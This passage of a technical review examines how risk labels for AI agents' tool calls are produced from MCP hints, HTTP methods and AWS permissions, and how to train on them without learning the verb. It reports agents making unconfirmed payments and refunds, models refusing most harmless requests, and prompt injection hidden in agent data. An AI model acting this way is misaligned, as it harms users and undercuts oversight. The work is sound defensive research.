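Waghmare and Sufi compared tools' hints with their own registry, which labels actions by how far they can be undone. They converted each tool's hints to the registry's five levels, with read-only tools at the lowest level and all other open-world tools at the highest. The two labels differed for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. The hints indicated a higher risk than the registry for 85 of these and a lower risk for 33.

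Many of the differences wouldn't affect a client that only decides whether to ask for approval. For that decision, the hints were more lenient than the registry on 20 tools and stricter on 41.

These figures measure disagreement rather than error because the registry's own labels are drafts. In the human review of 148 ratings, the reviewer agreed with the registry on 75, rated 67 higher and rated six lower. If the reviewer was right, the registry often understates how hard an action is to undo, and the hints may be too lenient on more than 20 tools. But the reviewer mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so this evidence is weak too.

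### Descriptions that leave out what the code does

Many labellers never see a tool's code, so their labels can only be as accurate as the descriptions they read. The three models in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, for example, rated tools from their names and descriptions.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues checked tool descriptions against code in 2,214 MCP servers written in Python (*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, June 2026). For each tool, their software collected the main function, the functions it called (up to three levels deep) and any sensitive operations, such as sending data over a network. They then asked a language model whether the description matched the code and, in a second question, whether it didn't. If the answers conflicted, a third query decided. They asked both questions because the model's answer depended on the wording. When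 asked only whether the description matched, the model missed more than half of the real mismatches in a test sample.

The software found mismatches in 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of the 19,200 collected and 11.20% of the 17,030 that had both a description and code to compare. At least one mismatched tool appeared on 35% of the servers.

People checked 200 tools that the software had called consistent and 200 that it had called inconsistent. They found five missed mismatches in the first group and eight false ones in the second. From this sample, Shi and colleagues report that the software catches 97% of mismatches, but that figure is too high for the full collection, where consistent tools are far more common. Five misses in 200 would mean about 380 among the 15,123 tools called consistent. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the estimated share of mismatched tools from 11.20% to about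 13% and lowers the share of mismatches caught to about 83%.

Most mismatches have little to do with risk. The most common kind, at 35.4%, is a description that promises something the tool can't do. Undeclared side effects are the main problem in 24.8% of mismatches, or about 470 tools. This group combines undisclosed state changes with data leaks and heavy use of computing resources, so it doesn't give a rate for state changes alone. It also leaves out some state changes, because the researchers counted each tool only under its main problem.

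Their examples show how a labeller could be misled:

| Description | What the code does | Consequence for a label |
|---|---|---|
| Runs database queries "safely" | Runs any SQL command and saves the changes | A deletion could look like a search |
| Submits an order after the user approves it | Submits the order without asking | The label could assume a safeguard that doesn't exist |
| Saves generated code to a file | Also makes the file executable | The label could miss a change of permissions |
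| Converts a local PDF file to text | Uploads the file to an outside service | The label could miss a disclosure |

An earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), compared the documentation of 10,240 servers with their code. For 13.6% of the servers, the documentation covered less than 80% of what the code did. One server presented its GitHub connection as read-only but contained an undocumented function for changing a user's information.

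Neither study tested MCP hints. A developer who forgets to mention a side effect in the description could also forget it when setting the hints, but nobody has measured how often the two errors occur together. Comparing hints with descriptions would not reveal side effects that are missing from both.

### A test of labels taken from HTTP methods

Servers that developers build around existing REST APIs are the most likely to have inherited labels. *From REST to MCP* (2025) examined which API operations these servers offer as tools. Developers left out at least three quarters of the operations of every type measured, and 93% of the destructive ones. Reads and listings were the most likely to become tools, so errors in the labels for GET could affect a large share of these servers' tools. But the study didn't check whether the labels were right.

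Only one study seems to have tested labels based solely on HTTP methods, and only as a side check. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?*, studied when replacing an agent's long history with a summary does harm. They suspected that the harm might depend on whether the agent had already changed something. They used 590 recorded histories from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and labelled GET functions as reads and all others as writes.

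Two language models classified the same 119 functions as reads or writes without knowing their HTTP methods, and both agreed with the HTTP label every time. This is encouraging, but AppWorld is a tidy environment built for testing agents, and only 76 of the functions used GET. Even if those 76 were a random sample of real functions, finding no errors among them would be consistent with a true error rate of almost 4%.

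The labels were also much less useful than they were accurate. According to the HTTP methods, the agent had written something in 494 of the 590 histories, but in 368 of those it had only logged in or made similar session calls. The other 126 contained a change to data that mattered for the task. Since agents usually log in early, "has written something" mostly meant that the agent had been working for a while. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had to separate session calls from other writes to see this.

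Agreement about reads and writes also leaves disclosure untested. One AppWorld function that a labeller could correctly classify as a read is called show_account_passwords.

There seems to be no comparable test of labels based on cloud access levels. AWS publishes the access level of each permission and the operations that require that permission, so researchers could test the labels by calling those operations in a test account and recording what changes, what data comes back and what each call costs.

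## How can inherited labels be used in training data without teaching their errors?

"Safe" labels are still useful if about one in twenty is wrong, as the rough estimate for MCP hints suggests. Weak supervision is a way to train models on labels that are easy to produce but often wrong. People write simple rules, such as "GET is low risk" or "Read is low risk". Each rule labels the examples it applies to, and software combines the results. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) laid the mathematical foundations for this method.

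### Coverage, accuracy and abstention

*Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) defines such a rule as a function λ: X → Y ∪ {⊥}, where X is the set of examples, Y is the set of possible labels, and ⊥ means that the rule abstains and gives no label. Ratner and colleagues describe each rule by its coverage, the probability that it labels an example, and its accuracy, the probability that a label it gives is right.

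Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 tool calls, 600 of which use GET. The builder's rule is "GET is low risk, otherwise abstain", so its coverage is 60%. Reviewers later find that 30 of the 600 GET calls had serious consequences, so the rule's accuracy on the calls it labels is 95%.

The more common rule, "GET is low risk and everything else is high risk", covers 100% of requests. But the 400 extra labels are for methods such as POST, which are weak evidence about harm. If the rule abstains on those requests, a better rule can label them, such as one that checks whether a GraphQL request is a query or a mutation.

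The 95% accuracy is also misleading, because the rule missed every serious call among the 600. The simplest model in *Data Programming* gives each rule a single accuracy and assumes that both labels are equally common. Neither assumption suits tool calls, so a builder should measure the error rates of low-risk and high-risk labels separately.

### Combining votes without counting one twice

When several rules label the same call, the simplest way to combine their labels is a majority vote. A label model instead estimates each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree, without needing the correct labels. It then gives more weight to the more accurate rules and returns a probability for each label, such as 80% low risk and 20% high risk.

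The calculation depends on whether the rules' errors are independent. Suppose they are, and that low and high risk are equally likely at the start. Again with invented numbers, the HTTP rule is right 80% of the time and labels the call "low", while a rule based on the tool's description is right 90% of the time and labels it "high". The first label gives odds of 4 to 1 for low risk and the second gives 9 to 1 for high risk, so the combined odds are 9 to 4 that the call is high risk, a probability of 69%.

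The builder then adds the access level, which is also right 80% of the time and also votes "low". If its mistakes are independent, the two low votes bring the odds to 16 to 9 in favor of low risk, a probability of 64%. If the access level only repeats the HTTP method, it adds no evidence and the call should stay high risk, but counting it as a separate vote would change the label to low.

*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach et al., 2017) describes an extreme case with ten labeling rules. Five always vote alike and are right half the time. The other five make independent mistakes and are right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the five identical rules are 100% accurate and the five good ones are 50% accurate.

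HTTP methods and access levels are often related in this way because both tend to follow the provider's choice of verb. The S3 operation for fetching a file is called GetObject, uses the GET method and needs a Read permission. Azure's permission endings and the Kubernetes kubelet's verbs correspond to the HTTP method even more directly. IAM is an exception because it accepts GET for actions that AWS classes as Write.

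Even where a provider sets the HTTP method and the permission level separately, both labels can be wrong for the same calls, as they are for the mass export of customer records.

*Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) explains that some label models assume independent votes and others allow for related ones. Snorkel can search 100 rules and 10,000 examples for related pairs in about 15 seconds. But two rules that agree on 98% of calls may both be accurate or may share the same errors, and finding out which requires hand-checked calls. A simpler solution is to give the method and the access level one combined vote and look for other kinds of evidence.

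*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) combined different kinds of evidence to find wrong answers in tests of how well models turn questions into database queries. Some of its rules compared query results, others compared query structure, and others checked the wording of the question. Rules of different kinds had an average correlation of only 0.081, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. On 298 hand-checked tasks, the full system scored 0.919 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, compared with 0.890 for a majority vote of its four language models. For tool calls, the evidence could come from the provider's verb, the arguments, the tool's code, and a test run that records what changed and what data came back.

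Labels based only on the HTTP method need better evidence, because training on more sessions would only reinforce their mistakes. Ratner and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, a model trained on combined votes can improve at the same rate as one trained on hand-made labels. One condition is that an example's other features reveal nothing about its true label beyond what the votes already contain. Method-only labels break this condition because the word "export" in an address is a further warning that no rule uses.

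### When is a low-risk label good enough?

In the invented example, 30 of the 600 GET calls, or 5%, are serious. If missing a serious call is 50 times as bad as making a needless check, the threshold from earlier, c/(L + c), is 1/51, or about 2%. Because 5% is above that threshold, the builder should mark the whole group as high risk.

The alternative is an override list, which names exceptions to the inherited rule. Suppose the list marks 25 of the 30 serious calls as high risk. That leaves 5 serious calls among the other 575, or about 0.9%, which is below the threshold, so the builder can trust the low-risk label for those calls.

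| Labels for the 600 calls | Serious calls missed | Needless checks | Total cost, in needless checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low risk | 30 | 0 | 1,500 |
| All high risk | 0 | 570 | 570 |
| Low risk except for the 25 overrides | 5 | 0 | 250 |

The list doesn't have to be precise. It could also wrongly flag 300 harmless calls and still be slightly better than checking everything, but it must find at least 19 of the 30 serious calls in this example. The result also depends on how much worse a miss is than a check. If a miss were 200 times as bad, the threshold would be 0.5%, and the remaining 575 calls would be too risky to mark as low.

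Finding 25 of 30 may be optimistic for a keyword list. The program Yao and colleagues used to find destructive tools missed 83% of them. An override list that missed the same share would catch 5 of the 30 and leave 25 serious calls among 595, or 4.2%, which is about twice the threshold.

A builder therefore has to check a random sample of the calls that the list does not cover. If a sample of 100 contains no serious calls, the true rate could still be 3%. The builder needs a little over 150 sampled calls, none of them serious, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%.

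### Building an override list

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, have published rules that a builder could adapt. They studied 789 applications made of small programs that run on AWS, and found that 47.7% held permissions they didn't need. To estimate what an intruder could do with an application's permissions, they sorted each permission in three steps:

1. They apply exceptions for particular services. Getting a value from Secrets Manager counts as credential access, for example, while listing the secrets counts only as reconnaissance. Stopping CloudTrail, which logs activity in the account, counts as defence evasion.
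2. If no exception applies, they try keyword rules in a fixed order, and the first match decides. The order is credential access, privilege escalation, data destruction, denial of service, resource hijacking, data exfiltration, data tampering and reconnaissance.
3. If no keyword rule matches, the permission goes into the category "Other".

The exceptions have to come first because keywords are crude. The permission iam:GetAccessKeyLastUsed only lets someone see when a key was last used, but the keyword rules alone would class it as credential access because its name contains both "get" and "key". An exception for reading and listing in IAM puts it under reconnaissance.

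Taken literally, the published rules sort some permissions from earlier sections like this:

| Permission | AWS access level | Category |
|---|---|---|
| secretsmanager:GetSecretValue | Read | Credential access |
| s3:GetObject | Read | Data exfiltration |
| iam:PassRole | Write | Privilege escalation |
| s3:DeleteBucket | Write | Data destruction |
| s3:CreateBucket | Write | Other |
| sqs:DeleteMessage | Write | Other |

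The categories in the first three rows are a clear improvement on the access levels because each one names the danger. In the last two rows, "Other" covers both creating an empty bucket and deleting what may be the only record of an order, so it should count as an abstention and not as low risk.

The rules match keywords anywhere in a name, so they can also match by accident. For example, elasticloadbalancing:RegisterTargets changes where a service sends its traffic, but it would count as reconnaissance because "Target" contains "get".

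A list designed around intruders also has gaps when used for agents. None of its categories covers contacting other people, so the permission to send an email, ses:SendEmail, falls under "Other" too. This may be the most important permission to flag for an agent that writes to customers. The builder would have to add exceptions for messages, payments and the risky reads that security specialists have already listed.

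The overrides should replace the inherited label instead of being averaged with it. *Data Programming* says that one rule "fixes" another in this way if it usually votes only where the other has voted, disagrees with it and is right.

### Labels from arguments and descriptions

The tiers Younesi uses depend on a call's arguments, so unlike an override list for permissions, they can separate two calls that use the same permission in different ways.

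| Tier | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reads only | Searching a calendar within a range of dates |
| R1 | A reversible change with little impact | Saving a draft email, renaming one's own file |
| R2 | A change that outsiders can see, or that affects money or privacy | Emailing an outsider, sharing a file outside the company |
| R3 | A destructive change or one that is hard to reverse | Deleting a recurring event, permanently deleting a file |

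The tiers separate saving a draft from sending it, though a web service might well use POST for both. Younesi fixed the rules before testing and so could not adjust the tiers to improve the results.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the tiers helped. Younesi's system lets a small model handle easy steps and sends difficult ones to a larger model, using the tier as one of several signals. On 52 test tasks, the system completed 82.7% both with and without the risk signals when both versions sent the same number of steps to the larger model. It made two wrong calls at R2 or above with the signals and three without them. The test contained no R3 actions.

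Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTARMOR*, generate labels from tool descriptions before the agent runs. Their software, developed at ByteDance, works through each description in four steps:

1. It lists the tool's parameters.
2. It works out whether each parameter contains data or only points to it, as a file path does, and whether the tool reads or writes that data.
3. It works out which parameters the result depends on.
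4. It assesses the risk from where the tool comes from, whether it reads or writes, whether it could leak data and whether it could do something dangerous.

Each parameter and result then gets two labels, one for confidentiality (who may read it) and one for integrity (who may change it). A tool that sends private files to a stranger can therefore get a different warning from a tool that corrupts them, a distinction that neither HTTP methods nor access levels provide. The registry can also record side effects that don't appear in a call's result, such as the folder that "git clone" creates on the user's computer.

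In tests with malicious instructions hidden in the data that agents read, the full system reduced successful attacks from 41% to 3%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73% to 72%. These figures don't show how many labels were right, because the system also tracks how data moves between calls. Wang and colleagues assume that tools behave as specified, but roughly one tool in eight may have a description that doesn't match its code.

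AgentArmor uses default labels when nothing better is available. For example, it treats anything a tool returns as untrustworthy. That is sensible for a guard, but in training data a default should count as an abstention, because nobody has examined the tool.

### Learning the verb instead of the consequence

A model trained on inherited labels may learn that "get" means safe and "delete" means dangerous. Research on similar shortcuts suggests that this is a real danger, but no study seems to have tested it directly by training a model on labels from HTTP methods or cloud access levels and checking whether it learned these associations.

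The closest evidence comes from Kovalenko and Redchych, who trained a small model on office tools and then tested it in an online shop with 17 tools that were not in its training data. Before training, the model made 7 payments, cancellations or refunds without confirmation in 547 tasks. After training, it made 24 or 37, depending on the training data, although it completed about 99% of its tasks with the office tools. In three other small models, the number of such calls rose from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39.

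The training data taught the model to ask for confirmation before certain calls, but the tool descriptions didn't include the effect labels. Kovalenko and Redchych concluded that the model had learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools. They then added the labels to the descriptions and renamed the office tools in a third of the office sessions. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance.

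People declared the labels in that experiment by hand, and the labels were presumably mostly right, but the model still learned the wrong cue. Inherited labels should make this more likely. If every GET call in the data is marked as low risk, the verb predicts the label perfectly, and information about the call's consequences can't improve the model's predictions.

Safety training can produce the same kind of shortcut. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes a test with 150 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that contained the same sensitive words. A model trained with a standard method blocked 98.67% of the harmful requests but also refused 94.67% of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would have shown the high block rate and missed the mistaken refusals.

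A single word can also change whether a model uses a tool at all. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that models often called a tool when asked to "write" a piece of code, but could answer in text when asked to "discuss" the same code. This is partly reasonable, since someone who wants to discuss code may not want anything changed. The difficulty in assigning a risk label is telling whether a change in wording also changes the consequences.

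### A test with matched calls

A builder can use pairs of calls that differ in only one respect to test whether a model judges risk by the method or permission instead of the effect. The model should give both calls the same label when only the method differs, and different labels when only the effect differs.

| First call | Second call | What changes | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a Telegram message by GET | Delete the same message by POST | Method | Same |
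| Attach an IAM policy to a user by GET | Attach the same policy by POST | Method | Same |
| PATCH a GitHub project to fix a typo | PATCH the same project to make it public | Effect | Different |
| Delete a secret with a waiting period | Delete the same secret immediately | Effect | Different |

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses a similar design to find out whether misleading cues make models call tools unnecessarily. The researchers ask each question with and without a cue, such as the tag "[CODE]", and subtract one rate of tool calls from the other. For risk labels, two such differences are useful:

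- Δ(method) = P(high risk | POST, same effect) − P(high risk | GET, same effect)
- Δ(effect) = P(high risk | serious, same method) − P(high risk | harmless, same method)

A model that has learned the consequence should have a Δ(method) near 0 and a Δ(effect) near 1. Suppose a model labels 200 test calls, 50 of each kind, with these invented results:

| | Harmless calls marked high risk | Serious calls marked high risk |
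|---|---|---|
| GET | 5 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| POST | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

Here Δ(method) is 0.7 and Δ(effect) is 0.1, so the model is mostly reacting to the method. It labels 55% of the matched calls correctly. On ordinary data, where the method and the effect might agree 95% of the time, the model would label 86.5% correctly, and the builder might never notice the problem.

The test is fair only if the model can work out the effect from what it sees, such as the tool's description and the arguments. The builder should confirm each effect by running the call in a test account. Some of the test tools should come from services that are missing from the training data, and some should have new names, because the habits in Kovalenko and Redchych's experiment didn't carry over to unfamiliar tools.

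Matched pairs can also go into the training data, as long as the builder keeps the test pairs separate. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier trained this way. For each category of harmful request, its developers generated harmless requests with the same topic and vocabulary, so only the intent differed. The training method in *DeShortcut-Align* reduced refusals of harmless requests from 94.67% to 32.67%, and the model still blocked 98.00% of harmful requests, almost the same share as before. The researchers created the harmless test requests with a procedure from their own method, which may overstate the improvement.

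The equivalent for tool calls would be to pair every harmless GET in the data with a serious one, and every serious POST with a harmless one, so that the verb no longer predicts the label. Builders should repeat the shop test after any such change. When Kovalenko and Redchych added examples that taught their model to decline requests its tools couldn't serve, unconfirmed calls in the shop rose from 24 to 64.

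### Keeping the source of each label

Some inherited labels will turn out to be wrong after the dataset is finished. A builder can correct them without starting again if each record shows where its label came from. For the customer export, a record might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Call | GET /customers/export?last_order_before=2020 |
| Service and version | Customer API 3.2 |
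| Inherited vote | Low risk, from the rule "GET is low risk", version 1 |
| Source of the rule | RFC 9110, June 2022 |
| Evidence group | Provider's verb (counts as one vote with the access level) |
| Other votes | Description rule: abstains |
| Override | High risk, from the rule "bulk export of personal data", version 4 |
| Consequences | Change of state: no. Disclosure: yes. Money spent: unknown |
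| Evidence | A test run on 3 November 2026 returned 40,000 names and addresses |
| Final label | High risk, high confidence |
| Checked by | Reviewer 12, 4 November 2026 |
| Previous label | Low risk, 12 October 2026 |

The record keeps the inherited vote after the override replaces it, so the builder can later count how often the GET rule was wrong. It also keeps the consequences separate and allows "unknown" as an answer. The builder should remove passwords and personal data from the arguments before storing the record.

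The confidence field lets the training software give doubtful labels less weight. In *Snorkel*, Ratner and colleagues give an example without such weighting, where one source of labels is accurate but covers few cases and the other is less accurate but covers many. Using the better source where possible and the weaker one elsewhere gives an accuracy of 60.3%, only slightly better than the weaker source alone. They recommend weighting labels from the better source more heavily to pass information about each label's source to the model.

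Yeboah-Duako and Datta keep similar information in their table of the permissions that each AWS operation needs. Six methods propose or check entries, and those that propose them have fixed weights. For instance, a permission suggested by an operation's name gets two points, and one found in the official reference gets three. Four or more points count as high confidence, two or three as medium, and fewer as low. The table also flags permissions that the software inferred from a name but didn't find in the official list.

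Dates and versions matter because a policy can change after a builder has labelled the calls it covers, as with ReadOnlyAccess. According to Yeboah-Duako and Datta, AWS accidentally added s3:GetObject in December 2021 to a policy that was meant to let its support staff see information about files but not their contents.

Suppose a builder had marked every Kubernetes "get" permission as low risk before the January 2026 warning about nodes/proxy. If each record included the name of the rule used to label it, a short program could find the affected calls, add an override and recalculate their labels. Without that name, someone would have to review every low-risk call in the dataset. Any model already trained on the old labels would still need to be retrained and put through the matched-call test again.
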